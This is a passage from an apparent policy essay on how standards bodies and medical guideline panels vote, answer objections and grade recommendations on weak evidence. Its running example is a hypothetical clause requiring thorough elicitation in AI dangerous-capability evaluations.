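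Advice without a citation can still be sound. Recording the settings, for example, hardly needs a trial to justify it. Separating the tuning data from the final test data rests on basic statistics, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. But the Network uses "should" both for this separation and, a few lines later, for the share of items to put into tuning, which it admits is a rule of thumb. Ignoring the rule of thumb may do no harm, while tuning on the test data can ruin the result. Readers have to find this difference in the footnotes and in softening words such as "typically".

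The citations are also circular. NIST said the consensus reflected much of its own work, including the draft of AI 800-2. The Network then based its July document on that draft. If NIST now cites the Network in a final version, three documents will appear to support practices that came largely from one agency's experience. A panel looking for evidence on the elicitation clause should count them as one source until it finds the studies behind them.

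### Two documents that print a strength

Some documents show a grade for each practice. FUTURE-AI, a guideline on AI in healthcare that Karim Lekadir and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2025, contains 30 practices from 117 experts in 50 countries. The experts marked each practice as "recommended" or "highly recommended", once for research prototypes and once for tools ready for use with patients. A developer can therefore see which practices matter more once a tool is ready for patients.

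The experts set the grades through a consensus process, commenting and voting over several rounds (a version of the Delphi method). The guideline doesn't give a separate evidence rating with each grade. "Highly recommended" therefore means that the experts considered a practice important, whether it is well tested or merely sensible.

IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, has a finer scale. It covers equipment such as a chemical plant's emergency shutdown system and sorts safety functions into four integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously, level 1 requires less than one dangerous failure in about 11 years of operation, and level 4 less than one in about 11,000 years. For each level, tables in the standard give every engineering technique one of four grades: "highly recommended", "recommended", no recommendation, or "not recommended".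 A few hardware techniques are mandatory.

The 2010 edition makes no recommendation at level 1 for formal methods, which use mathematics to specify exactly what a program has to do. It recommends them at levels 2 and 3 and highly recommends them at level 4. The same studies of formal methods apply at every level, so the grade rises because failure matters more. That is a legitimate reason for stronger advice, as it was when the panel considered dangerous capabilities. But a grade that rises for this reason can't also measure the evidence.

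The standard describes the techniques in a separate part, with references that mostly help engineers understand and apply them. It doesn't rate the certainty that a technique reduces dangerous failures. Such a rating would be hard to produce because nobody can run a shutdown system for 11,000 years to see whether formal methods helped, so the grades have to rest largely on engineering judgement. The same tables advise against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at levels 2 to 4. A reader can't tell from the grade whether the committee had seen such systems fail or was just being careful.

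AI panels should copy IEC 61508's rule that an engineer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to explain why and get the safety assessor to agree. The rule gives a recommendation some force without making it mandatory, and a committee could later use the explanations to find where its advice doesn't fit.

### The elicitation clause at three strengths

A panel could use the same idea to divide the elicitation clause into three provisions, each with a line about the evidence. The strongest would apply when a developer wants to publish a model's weights:

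> A developer shall not publish a model's weights on the basis of a report that the model lacks a dangerous capability, unless the evaluator tested it with at least two scaffolds and ten times the default computing budget.
>
> *Evidence: very low certainty that this reduces wrong reports. Required because nobody can recall published weights.*

For other tests of severe dangers, the panel would recommend elicitation and require only an explanation from those who skip it:

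> Before reporting that a model lacks a dangerous capability, an evaluator whose computing budget is at the low end of the usual range should test it with at least two scaffolds and ten times that budget. An evaluator who does not do so shall state the reason in the report.
>
> *Evidence: very low certainty that this reduces wrong reports; moderate certainty that it raises scores on some tests. Informed evaluators may choose differently.*

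The weakest version would cover everything else:

> Before reporting that a model lacks any other capability, the evaluator may adjust the prompts, tools and settings to suit the model.
>
> *Evidence: very low certainty that this reduces wrong reports. Optional because a mistake usually costs little.*

A permission like this is useful, even though nobody had forbidden elicitation, if another part of the standard calls for giving every model the same prompts so that the scores are comparable. The Network recognises this conflict. Identical prompts allow a fair comparison of how models respond to them, but a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what the model can do.

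All three provisions have the same rating for the most important outcome, although one is a requirement and another is optional. The panel chose the verbs based on how serious a mistake would be, and the evidence lines show this. Those lines should also state that "two scaffolds" and "ten times" are the panel's own figures, which no study has compared with three scaffolds or five times the budget. Auditors won't be able to check the requirements until "dangerous capability", "default computing budget" and "the low end of the usual range" are defined.

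The evidence lines could go in notes under the provisions, with the full ratings in a Technical Report. Because a report needs only a simple majority, the committee could update the ratings after a new study comes out, without reopening the standard.

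## Voting and answering objections

After a panel has worded the elicitation clause at three strengths, it still has to approve the text, and some members will object. Under some rules, too many objections stop the text. Other rules require a reply to each objection, however few members share it. Evidence specialists have the most to gain from a right to a reply because there are usually few of them. On a panel of 30, a lone specialist who points out that nobody has tested a clause has about 3 per cent of the vote.

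### Counting objections

ISO committees judge consensus during drafting and count votes afterwards. The chair decides whether the participating countries have reached consensus. ISO/IEC recognise "sustained opposition" only if an important part of the interests concerned has maintained its objection in minuted meetings. The committee's leaders then have to hear the objectors and try in good faith to satisfy them, but they don't have to succeed, and they alone decide whether consensus exists. If they are in doubt, the draft can advance to the next stage with a two-thirds vote of the participating countries.

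Once the formal ballots begin, sustained opposition has no further role and the outcome depends on numbers. The draft standard described earlier, with 21 votes for and 9 against, failed because more than a quarter of the votes were negative. ISO/IEC leave out abstentions, however, and also any negative vote that comes without a technical comment. Excluding a few votes reverses the result:

| Negative votes excluded | For | Against | Share against | Result |
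|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 9 | 30% | Fails |
| 1 | 21 | 8 | 27.6% | Fails |
| 2 | 21 | 7 | 25% | Passes |
| 3 | 21 | 6 | 22.2% | Passes |

With three votes excluded, the draft passes comfortably. Excluding two is enough, because the rule allows exactly a quarter of the votes to be negative. Supporters could get the same result by persuading two opponents to abstain. The Directives encourage a country to abstain if it has no national consensus or lacks expert input. This is sensible advice, but it makes it easier for the remaining countries to pass a draft that few people understand.

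The exclusion rule is current. ISO (2026) told its members in May that the new edition of the Directives would take effect on 5 October and replace the separate supplements that ISO, IEC and their joint committee had used. A committee can't simply throw out comments it dislikes. If a country's comments are not clearly technical, the committee manager has two weeks to contact that country, and if the two can't agree, the dispute goes to the management board.

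This rule is less clear about objections to evidence. "No study shows that ten times the default budget reduces wrong reports, so change 'shall' to 'should'" very probably counts as a technical comment, but "We are not convinced" hardly does. A country that doubts the evidence should therefore name the provision, say what evidence is missing and propose new wording.

Countries that vote for a draft standard don't have to give a reason. But when ISO/IEC set up a new technical committee, they ignore any vote, for or against, that lacks a justification. If they applied that rule to standards, the 21 supporters would each have to explain why they thought the draft was good enough. Some would write only a sentence, but a reader could at least see whether they had relied on studies, on experience or on the wish to have a standard soon.

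Countries also vote on the whole document, not clause by clause. Suppose a draft on AI testing contains 60 sensible provisions and the elicitation clause. A country that objects only to that clause can't make its approval conditional on a change. It can reject the whole draft, or approve it and hope the committee acts on its comment. Many countries would probably accept one doubtful requirement to get the rest, and the clause would then appear to have their support.

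CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations behind JTC 21, take a country's size into account. Under their rules (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), a European standard passes in CEN if it receives at least 55 per cent of the votes and the countries in favour have at least 65 per cent of the population of all countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71 per cent of the weighted votes. Neither has a separate limit on opposition. In CEN, the same result of 21 to 9 would pass if the nine opponents had a tenth of the population, but fail if they had 36 per cent. Members must justify negative votes, but the clause on counting excludes only abstentions, so three unexplained objections would apparently still count.

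For standards that the European Commission has requested, as it did for the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC count votes twice, once for all members and once for "Blue-type" members, chiefly the national bodies of EU countries. If the Blue-type members approve a draft, it passes even if the full membership rejects it. If only the full membership approves, the draft is "pending". Under CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, the committee then has two weeks to discuss the matter before it goes to the technical boards, where the Blue-type members make the final decision if there is no consensus.

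When a European standard passes on the full count, every member must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard, whether or not it voted in favour. If the standard passes only on the Blue-type count, members outside that count are bound only if they voted for it. ISO members have no such duty under the voting rules. A narrow majority can therefore give a standard based on thin evidence more force in Europe than at ISO, particularly when the standard has legal effect under the AI Act.

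### Requiring an answer

ISO committees must respond to every comment on a committee draft and on the later draft that goes out for public enquiry. After the enquiry, the committee's secretariat circulates the comments with its observation on each. The rules don't specify how thorough a response must be, so a committee can answer "not accepted" without giving its reasons.

IEEE has stricter rules, set out in its standards association's *Standards Board Operations Manual*. A draft needs 75 per cent approval from a balloting group, and at least 75 per cent of the group must return a ballot. No interest category, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the group, though members choose their own category. As at ISO, a negative vote without a comment doesn't count against approval. The group handling comments must record whether it accepted, revised or rejected each proposed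 change, and explain any revision or rejection.

If a negative vote remains unresolved, all the balloters receive the objector's name, the exact text of the comment and the group's reply, and can then change their votes. Suppose one evidence specialist in a group of 80 objects that nobody has compared using two scaffolds with using three. The objection has almost no effect on the count, but the group must show it and the reply to the other 79 members. If the reply is weak, some of them may change their votes, so the objection can still succeed after the first ballot.

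This procedure still lets the group handling comments set aside some objections and new evidence. The group can rule a comment out of scope if it gives specific reasons, and if it rules out all of an objector's comments, it may treat the objector's vote as having been cast without comment. Once a draft has 75 per cent approval, new comments must also concern parts that have changed, are affected by those changes or are still in dispute. If a study of elicitation came out at that point and nobody had yet objected to the clause it concerned, the group could leave the study for the next revision.

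ISO and the European bodies are stricter about late comments. ISO files comments on the final ballot for future consideration and allows no technical changes to an approved draft. CEN and CENELEC do much the same, except that their technical boards can approve limited changes to prevent a deficient standard. Their committees can also skip the final vote after a successful enquiry. A country that learns during ISO's final ballot of a study that undermines the standard can vote against it, but can't get the committee to fix it.

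In the United States, the American National Standards Institute accredits the organisations that write American National Standards. ANSI (2025) gives anyone with a direct and material interest the right to state a position and its basis, to have it considered, and to appeal. The organisations must also tell objectors in writing what they did about each objection and why. ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that these requirements remained in effect unchanged.

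ANSI's requirements can bind NIST too. According to NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025), its information technology laboratory develops these standards by canvass, which means sending the draft to interested parties for a vote, and ANSI's requirements take precedence on procedure. NIST guidance such as AI 800-2 falls outside this system, so the agency may have to reply in writing to an objection to one document but not to an objection to another on a similar subject.

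The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, goes furthest in putting answers to objections ahead of vote counts. It has no formal membership, so it has no defined set of voters. Its working groups look for "rough consensus", which Pete Resnick explained in a 2014 memo, RFC 7282. The chair checks whether the group has addressed every objection rather than counting supporters. Addressing an objection means considering it seriously and having a reason to go ahead, which may be that the problem is real but worth accepting. Participants sometimes hum to show which option they prefer, but Resnick treats the hum as a way to start discussion and find objections.

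On this view, a proposal with 100 supporters and 5 opponents may lack rough consensus if the five have found a flaw that nobody can answer. A proposal may also have rough consensus with only 5 supporters if its 100 opponents offer no technical reason for objecting. The steel companies' 230 recruits would have had very little effect at a meeting run this way.

| Body | What a text needs | What objectors are owed |
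|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Two-thirds of participating countries' votes in favour, no more than a quarter of all votes against | A response to each comment, except at the final ballot |
| CEN-CENELEC | In CEN, 55% of votes and 65% of population; in CENELEC, a majority of votes and 71% of weighted votes | A decision on each enquiry comment |
| IEEE SA | 75% return and 75% approval | Reasons for each change not accepted, and recirculation of unresolved objections |
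| ANSI | A vote under the developer's own accredited procedures | A written answer and a right of appeal |
| IETF | The chair's finding of rough consensus | Serious consideration of each technical objection |

Rough consensus relies heavily on the chair, who decides whether an objection has been answered well enough. That may work better for network protocols than for AI safety. Engineers can often settle an argument about a protocol by building it and seeing whether two programs can communicate, and the IETF's unofficial motto pairs rough consensus with "running code". Nobody can check so quickly whether the elicitation clause leads to better decisions. A chair who works for a testing company might sincerely regard "experienced evaluators all do this" as a complete answer.

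An AI panel could still follow part of the motto. Before approving the clause, it could ask three or four evaluators to apply the draft to the same model and compare their reports. The comparison would show whether competent people interpret "two scaffolds" the same way, though it wouldn't show that elicitation prevents harm.

When evidence is thin, the best arrangement is probably IEEE's combination of a vote count and a published reply to objections. A vote alone lets a majority ignore a good objection, while a duty to reply without a vote can leave the result to one person or let a determined objector delay the work for months. None of these bodies requires the panel to produce a study in reply. A panel may answer that the evidence is very uncertain but that model weights can't be withdrawn once published. That answer is legitimate and more useful to readers than the vote count.

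### A higher bar for strong recommendations

ISO countries approve a document by the same margin whether it contains requirements ("shall") or recommendations ("should"). Some medical panels ask for more agreement before they make a strong recommendation. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign adopted such a rule for the 2008 edition of its guidelines on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The panel could recommend a treatment only if at least half its members favoured it and fewer than 20 per cent preferred the alternative. It could make the recommendation strong only if at least 70 per cent endorsed it as strong.

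On a panel of nine, that means seven votes. If six members want to require elicitation and three want only to advise it, the clause becomes a conditional recommendation. This seems a reasonable default, because GRADE reserves strong recommendations for choices that nearly all informed people would make. If a third of a well-informed panel would choose differently, that is some evidence that its readers would too.

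A high voting threshold restrains a panel only if enough members disagree. *Transparent Development of the WHO Rapid Advice Guidelines* (Schünemann, Hill and colleagues, 2007) describes the World Health Organization panel that recommended oseltamivir for avian flu. The panel had 13 voting members, used GRADE, and voted only when discussion failed to produce agreement. The evidence behind all 27 of its recommendations was very weak, yet only two needed a vote. One was the strong recommendation to treat patients with oseltamivir, which needed a vote because it was uncertain whether the drug would do more good than harm. One member abstained and one voted for a weak recommendation. If the other 11 all voted for a strong one, it would have cleared a threshold of 70 or even 80 per cent.

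The panel relied on the danger of the disease, the lack of an alternative, the drug's fairly low cost, and its apparently few serious side effects. Schünemann and colleagues printed these reasons along with the vote, so a reader who disagrees can check each reason instead of seeing only the number 11.

An AI panel could adopt the 70 per cent rule for each "shall" and vote on those provisions separately before voting on the whole document. This would stop an unpopular requirement from passing because the rest of the standard is popular. It would do little to restrain a panel made up almost entirely of experienced evaluators, who might approve the elicitation clause by nine votes to none.

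### When members agree for different reasons

Even a large majority may not agree on why a recommendation is justified. Suppose a panel of nine can make a strong recommendation if the evidence is adequate or if one of GRADE's exceptions applies. Its members vote on requiring elicitation before a developer publishes a model's weights:

| Members | Is the evidence adequate? | Does an exception apply? | Strong recommendation? |
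|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Yes | No | Yes |
| Three | No | Yes | Yes |
| Three | No | No | No |
| Majority | No, by 6 to 3 | No, by 6 to 3 | Yes, by 6 to 3 |

Each member's votes are consistent, but the panel as a whole is inconsistent because it has adopted a strong recommendation while rejecting, by two to one, both of the grounds that could justify it. Whoever drafts the explanation has no accurate justification to give, since the panel found neither that the evidence was adequate nor that an exception applied.

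Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges, where a majority can find for one side even though a different majority rejects each argument that side needs. Christian List and Philip Pettit generalised it in 2002 and helped found the theory of judgment aggregation, which studies how groups combine their members' yes-or-no judgments. They proved that no procedure can always give complete and consistent group judgments on linked questions like these if it accepts any consistent combination of individual views, gives every member equal weight, and decides every question by the same rule. Majority voting on each question meets all three conditions, so it sometimes produces contradictions.

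A panel therefore has to give up either the recommendation or the claim that its members share a reason for it. If it votes only on the grounds and lets the conclusion follow, the recommendation fails. If it votes only on the conclusion, the recommendation passes. Both procedures are fair to the members, but they produce opposite results from the same opinions.

A simple calculation suggests how often each procedure errs. Suppose each of the nine members has a 70 per cent chance of judging each ground correctly, independently of the other members and of the other ground. If neither ground holds, a panel voting on the conclusion wrongly adopts the strong recommendation about 52 per cent of the time, because a member who is mistaken about either ground will vote yes. A panel voting on the grounds makes that error about 19 per cent of the time. If exactly one ground holds, which is enough to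 justify the recommendation, the panel wrongly rejects it about 2 per cent of the time when voting on the conclusion and about 9 per cent when voting on the grounds.

So voting on grounds is more cautious. A panel that worries mainly about imposing useless requirements should prefer it, while one that worries mainly about missing a catastrophe has some reason to vote on the conclusion. (The figures depend on the members judging independently. If several of them follow the same employer's policy, both procedures do worse.)

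Raising the threshold for the conclusion alone doesn't solve the problem. If four members accept only the evidence, four accept only the exception and one accepts neither, the recommendation passes by 8 to 1, but each ground still fails by 5 to 4. The panel can rule out this contradiction only by requiring a majority of more than two-thirds for every judgment, including the rejection of a ground. If more than two-thirds reject each ground, fewer than a third accept each one, so fewer than two-thirds can accept at least one of them. Under that rule, however, the panel in the table would reach no judgments, since each of its majorities is exactly two-thirds.

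Voting on grounds suits a standards panel better because a later committee will have to revise the standard. If the panel required elicitation because an exception applied, that committee can check whether the exception still applies. But if six members supported the requirement for two incompatible reasons, the committee won't know which new finding should change the rule.

A serious objection is that members can vote tactically. The three who believe in the exception may see that it will fail and declare the evidence adequate so that the recommendation passes anyway. GRADE partly prevents this because a panel rates the evidence before it discusses the recommendation. This panel had already rated the evidence for elicitation as very low certainty. If the chair treats that rating as settled, members can't reopen it when they see where the vote is heading. The only question left is then whether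 an exception applies, and with the votes in the table it doesn't.

### What a Delphi percentage means

In an open meeting, a senior or talkative member can influence how others vote. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s partly to avoid this. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, and the organisers report the answers back to them, usually without names. The experts answer again over several rounds until their views settle or time runs out.

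The STANDING Together recommendations tell people who compile or use health datasets how to describe the data's limits, so that medical AI doesn't work worse for some groups of patients. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 30 draft items came from a systematic review and a survey. In the first online round, 194 people rated each item on a five-point scale from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include", and 106 did so in the second. A third round, with 71 people, covered a single item that had come up late. Then 26 people met for two days in Birmingham, where they discussed the items, amended them on a screen and voted again.

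The surveys and the meeting used different thresholds. Each online survey round removed an item only if at least 75 per cent of respondents wanted it excluded. In the second round, an item would have survived even if 79 of the 106 respondents wanted it excluded. No item reached the threshold for removal. At the meeting, an item needed at least 70 per cent of the votes to stay in, which meant 19 of the 26 if nobody abstained. An item with 60 per cent support would therefore have passed every survey and failed at the meeting. The meeting removed three items that the surveys had kept and added one, which left 29.

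The STANDING Together meeting also voided any vote in which 10 per cent or more abstained, and the group then had to discuss the item again. With 26 people, three abstentions were enough, so three members who were unsure could make the others explain their views. ISO leaves abstentions out of the count, so a country that is unsure has no effect on the result. The STANDING Together rule would suit AI panels well, because "I can't tell from these studies" is often the most accurate position an evidence specialist can take.

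An agreement percentage from such a process shows what share of the people who answered in that round thought an item belonged in the document. If data scientists, doctors and patients all think a dataset's description should list the groups that are missing, the item is probably clear and acceptable to the people who will have to follow it. Alderman and colleagues also tested whether the recommendations were usable by interviewing 28 people who create or use health datasets and trying the draft on datasets about Covid-19, heart failure and mammography.

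The percentage of participants who agreed with an item doesn't show whether following it makes medical AI fairer, because nobody asked them to measure that. Researchers would have to compare AI tools built with and without the recommended documentation. The lack of such a comparison matters less for STANDING Together than it would for a more demanding rule, since most of its items call for people to disclose what they know about their data, and those who can't meet an item may explain why.

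A rise in support between rounds is also hard to interpret. Suppose 100 evaluators answer a survey about the elicitation clause, with 60 in favour and 40 against. If half of the opponents drop out before the next round and everyone else answers as before, support rises to 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent. The clause would then pass a 70 per cent threshold without anyone having changed their mind. Some people may also move towards the majority because they assume it knows something they don't. A panel that uses Delphi should report how the same people answered in each round and why they changed their answers, and report this separately from the certainty of the evidence.

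### Letting appointed chairs decide

The European Union wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI without asking participants to vote. The code, published on 10 July 2025, helps developers of large models show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and the chairs decided what to write after consulting participants. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment on three successive drafts, and model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

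The safety chapter contains something close to the elicitation clause. Its signatories commit to using state-of-the-art elicitation when they evaluate models for systemic risks, so that the tests don't understate what a model can do. If the chairs had needed two-thirds of participants in favor, or no more than a quarter against, they might have had to weaken this commitment or leave it out. Without such a threshold, they could keep a demanding provision because they thought the argument for it was good, even if many commenters disliked it.

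That freedom is an advantage only if the chairs weigh the evidence well, because no bloc of participants can stop them if they don't. The chairs also had no duty to answer each comment, so a participant whose objection disappeared between drafts might never learn why. The Commission and the member states' AI Board assessed the finished code and found it adequate but, as with harmonised standards, they were checking it against the law.

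Developers could also object by not signing the code. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A refusal is visible and burdens the company, which then has to show compliance by other means. Civil society groups that find the code too weak cannot object this way, because only developers can sign it.

### Who can say there was no consensus?

The vote-based system can also draw objections from outsiders, as a dispute over a software testing standard showed. ISO, IEC and IEEE published the first three parts of the standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, in 2013. In August 2014 the International Society for Software Testing, a professional group, started a petition to withdraw them and suspend work on the next two. Hundreds of testers signed. The petitioners quoted ISO's definition of consensus and argued that the standard didn't meet it, because there was significant disagreement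 and sustained opposition among professional testers.

Many of the critics believed that good testing depends on the project and that a general standard would encourage paperwork. They also feared that customers would write the standard into contracts, and testers would then have to follow it whether or not it helped.

Stuart Reid, who convened the working group, replied that consensus does not require unanimity. National bodies had reviewed the drafts and voted on them, and testers who disagreed could have taken part through those bodies. ISO didn't withdraw the standard, and the two remaining parts came out in 2015 and 2016. A technical report on testing AI-based systems was added to the series in 2020.

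Reid was right about the procedure. His position would be even stronger under the current Directives, because opposition counts as sustained only if it is raised in minuted meetings, so a petition would not qualify. The committee's leaders also decide whose interests are concerned. Testers who had never heard of the working group could therefore all oppose its standard without affecting the consensus.

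But the petitioners had a point that "consensus" in a standard's foreword sounds like agreement among the people who do the work, when it means agreement among those who took part. The petition doesn't prove that most testers disagreed either, since people who sign petitions are self-selected too. Nor can we tell from either side's numbers whether teams that follow the standard find more faults. That would require comparing teams that use it with teams that don't.

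AI evaluators could easily end up in the same position, because most of them work outside standards committees. If they first see the elicitation clause when a customer demands compliance, their objections will come too late for the ballot. A committee could reduce this risk by sending its draft directly to evaluators who aren't members and publishing its replies to their comments.

Only national bodies can appeal an ISO decision, and they have eight weeks to do so. An appeal against a subcommittee such as SC 42 goes first to its parent committee, then to the management board and finally to the council board. A national body may argue that the committee broke the rules or acted against the interests of trade, safety, health or the environment. However, ISO/IEC accept an appeal about a draft only if it raises a question of principle or if the draft's contents could damage ISO's or IEC's reputation.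 Weak evidence is not itself a ground for appeal, so a national body would have to frame its objection under one of the accepted grounds. Work on the draft continues during the appeal, up to and including the approval stage.

ANSI lets anyone with a direct and material interest appeal, and the IETF lets individual participants appeal. A testing company with five staff could use either procedure, but at ISO it would first have to persuade its national body to appeal. It would do better to get its evidence into that body's comments during drafting, when the committee has to respond and can still change the text.

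## How often recommendations outrun the evidence, and why

None of these voting rules stops a panel from requiring a practice on weak evidence. Medicine is the best place to learn how often that happens, because many medical panels rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation, so researchers can count the mismatches. Researchers call a strong recommendation discordant if the evidence for it has low or very low certainty.

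### Strong advice from the World Health Organization

*World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) covers WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012. In 43 of them, the panels used GRADE and rated both the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendations. Those 43 guidelines contained 456 recommendations, of which 289 were strong. Of the strong recommendations, 160 (55 per cent) were discordant, meaning that they were based on low-certainty evidence.

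The panels made strong recommendations 84 per cent of the time when certainty in the evidence was moderate or high, and 53 per cent of the time when it was low or very low. They took the evidence into account, but the second figure is too high under GRADE, which allows strong recommendations on weak evidence only as rare exceptions.

Alexander, Brito and colleagues, in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, then reviewed each of the 160 discordant recommendations. Only 25 fitted one of GRADE's five exceptions. For another 33, they thought the panel had graded the evidence too harshly and that certainty was really moderate or high. They classed 29 as good practice statements, advice with so much indirect support that it needs no formal review. The remaining 73 should have been conditional.

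Clear cases of overreach make up 16 per cent of all 456 recommendations, which is much less alarming than 55 per cent but still a lot for an organisation whose advice many poorer countries turn into policy.

A stated rationale is little reassurance that a recommendation is defensible, either. The panels gave one for 132 of the 160 recommendations. Even if all 87 defensible recommendations had a rationale, at least 45 of the 73 indefensible ones did too.

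*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* found a similar problem in a suite of national guidelines, where 96 of 151 strong recommendations had low or very low certainty or no studies at all. Surprisingly, panels made strong recommendations more often when certainty was very low (90 per cent of cases) or there were no studies (86 per cent) than when certainty was low (38 per cent). Emergencies explain some of this. One of the guidelines with only discordant strong recommendations dealt with life-threatening bleeding during surgery, where few people would want tentative advice. Panels may also find it easier to agree on firm advice when there are no disappointing results to argue about.

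### Consensus-based and evidence-based advice

Some medical societies label each recommendation as evidence-based or consensus-based. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA), which write guidelines together, tell their panels to follow the evidence where there is enough of it and otherwise to rely on expert opinion. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) does much the same.

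Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, used these labels to test whether panels are less careful when they work by consensus. They collected 2,528 recommendations from 81 guidelines, 1,434 in cardiology and 1,094 in oncology, and picked out the 908 for which the panels themselves had rated the evidence as low quality. They also cited earlier counts from three other organisations:

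| Recommendations | Number with weak evidence | Strong | Judged inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC/AHA, consensus-based | 200 | 115 (58%) | 111 (56%) |
| ACC/AHA, evidence-based | 304 | 117 (38%) | 95 (31%) |
| ASCO, consensus-based | 292 | 92 (32%) | 72 (25%) |
| ASCO, evidence-based | 112 | 30 (27%) | 10 (9%) |
| WHO | 302 | 160 (53%) | 73 (24%) |
| Endocrine Society | 256 | 121 (47%) | 33 (13%) |
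| UpToDate, an online reference for doctors | 4,335 | 366 (8%) | 145 (3%) |

In cardiology, the odds of a strong recommendation were 115 to 85 under consensus and 117 to 187 under the evidence-based approach, an odds ratio of about 2.2. Yao and colleagues got nearly the same ratio, 2.1 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 3.1), using a statistical model that accounts for similarities between recommendations in the same guideline.

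The oncology result is less reliable. The raw odds ratio is only about 1.3, but the model gives 2.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 7.8. Some oncology panels probably give strong advice more readily than others, and the model is meant to correct for that, but such a large correction makes the 2.9 hard to trust. For recommendations that fitted none of GRADE's exceptions, the model's odds ratios were 2.6 in cardiology and 5.1 in oncology (interval from 1.6 to 16).

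Yao and colleagues suspect that panels are less disciplined when they work under the consensus label, and they may be right. But panels use consensus mainly where studies are scarcest, so the two labels cover different questions, and comparing them doesn't show that working by consensus makes panels careless. The researchers also merged oncology's "insufficient" category with "low", which could hide a real difference in the evidence.

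Their idea of "inappropriate" is open to dispute too. Neither society had adopted GRADE's rules, which two of the researchers, Guyatt and Djulbegovic, helped to develop. The team also included good practice statements in its count. One example it gives of an inappropriate recommendation tells cardiologists to estimate a patient's individual risks, and discuss them with the patient, before a heart valve procedure. It is hard to imagine an informed patient objecting to that. If the WHO reviewers had counted in the same way, their figure would have been 135 recommendations (45 per cent of those with weak evidence) instead of 73.

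For other fields, the spread in the table matters more than any single odds ratio. The WHO, the Endocrine Society and UpToDate all call their recommendations evidence-based, yet their rates of strong advice on weak evidence range from 8 to 53 per cent. An organisation can evidently cover thousands of poorly studied questions without giving strong advice on half of them.

Reviewers also differ widely in how many discordant recommendations they consider appropriate. According to *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines*, 19 of 504 discordant recommendations in guidelines on traditional Chinese medicine were appropriate, compared with 91 of 104 in guidelines that used GRADE. In WHO guidelines, which also used GRADE, 25 of 160 were appropriate. The gap between the two GRADE figures probably reflects differences in how lenient the reviewers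 were as well as in how careful the panels were.

### How individual members judge

Finished recommendations don't show what each member thought. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2021), in *Certainty of evidence and intervention's benefits and harms are key determinants*, therefore surveyed 153 voting members of 12 panels about 2,941 recommendations. Where the benefits of a treatment outweighed its harms, they estimated the chance of a strong recommendation in favour at each level of certainty:

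| Certainty | Chance of a strong recommendation in favour | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.22 | 0.08 to 0.36 |
| Low | 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Moderate | 0.74 | 0.61 to 0.87 |
| High | 0.85 | 0.71 to 1.00 |

Members clearly respond to the evidence, though a chance of one in two at low certainty is still high by GRADE's standards.

An average of 0.22 could mean that about a fifth of the members favour strong advice on every poorly studied question, or that nearly all of them favour it on a fifth of the questions and almost none do on the rest. The difference matters because a voting threshold filters out scattered errors far better than shared ones. Suppose strong advice needs seven votes out of nine. If each member independently had a 0.22 chance of voting for it at very low certainty, the panel would adopt it about once in 1,700 votes. If members tended to favour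 it on the same questions, the panel would adopt it about one time in five.

The certainty of the evidence mattered much less when panels recommended against a treatment. *Structured decision-making drives guidelines panels' recommendations 'for' but not 'against' health interventions* (Djulbegovic, Reljic and colleagues) surveyed the members of eight haematology panels that used GRADE's evidence-to-decision form. Each step up in certainty multiplied the odds of a strong recommendation by about 3.6 when members recommended a treatment, but by 0.98 when they recommended against one. The second figure indicates almost no effect, although its interval (0.57 to 1.8) doesn't rule out a modest one.

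The researchers suspect a "yes" bias, since people accept a statement more readily than they reject one. They suggest that panels word nearly every question as a vote for something. An AI panel would then vote on "developers should keep the weights private" instead of "developers should not publish the weights". But they also say the panels may have done nothing wrong, because GRADE's exceptions come up more often in advice against a treatment, where a possible catastrophe can justify a firm recommendation on weak evidence.

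Members' own ratings often differed from what the group decided. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when ratings agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. For the strength of recommendations, kappa ranged from -0.01 to 0.64 across the panels. In at least two panels, you could have learned almost nothing about a typical member's view from the panel's official position.

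This happened despite ample discussion. *Evidence to Decision framework provides a structured "roadmap"* (2018) describes five haematology panels that spent 53 per cent of their discussion on research evidence. In the survey of 12 panels, members often changed their ratings after the meeting's discussion. Chairs and co-chairs did most of the talking, so a chair who misjudges a study can shift many votes.

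Evidence specialists and subject experts also tend to reach different judgements. On the eight haematology panels, the specialists were much less likely than the chairs to favour a strong recommendation for a treatment, though the estimate is imprecise. In another comparison, covering 612 ratings by 67 members of haematology, rheumatology and other panels, subject experts rated certainty higher after meetings than chairs and evidence specialists did. Where members had started from a high rating, the estimated gap was 1.3 levels on GRADE's four-level scale, enough to turn "low" into "moderate". The direction of this gap is more credible than its size, because the interval runs from 0.34 to 3.7 levels and combining chairs with specialists makes the difference between specialists and experts harder to see.

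### The reasons panel members gave

*A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2016) reports interviews with 13 people who had worked on discordant WHO guidelines. Eleven were panel chairs who were subject experts, and two were WHO officials. Alexander's doctoral thesis, *Clinical practice and public health guidelines* (2015), describes the interviews more fully.

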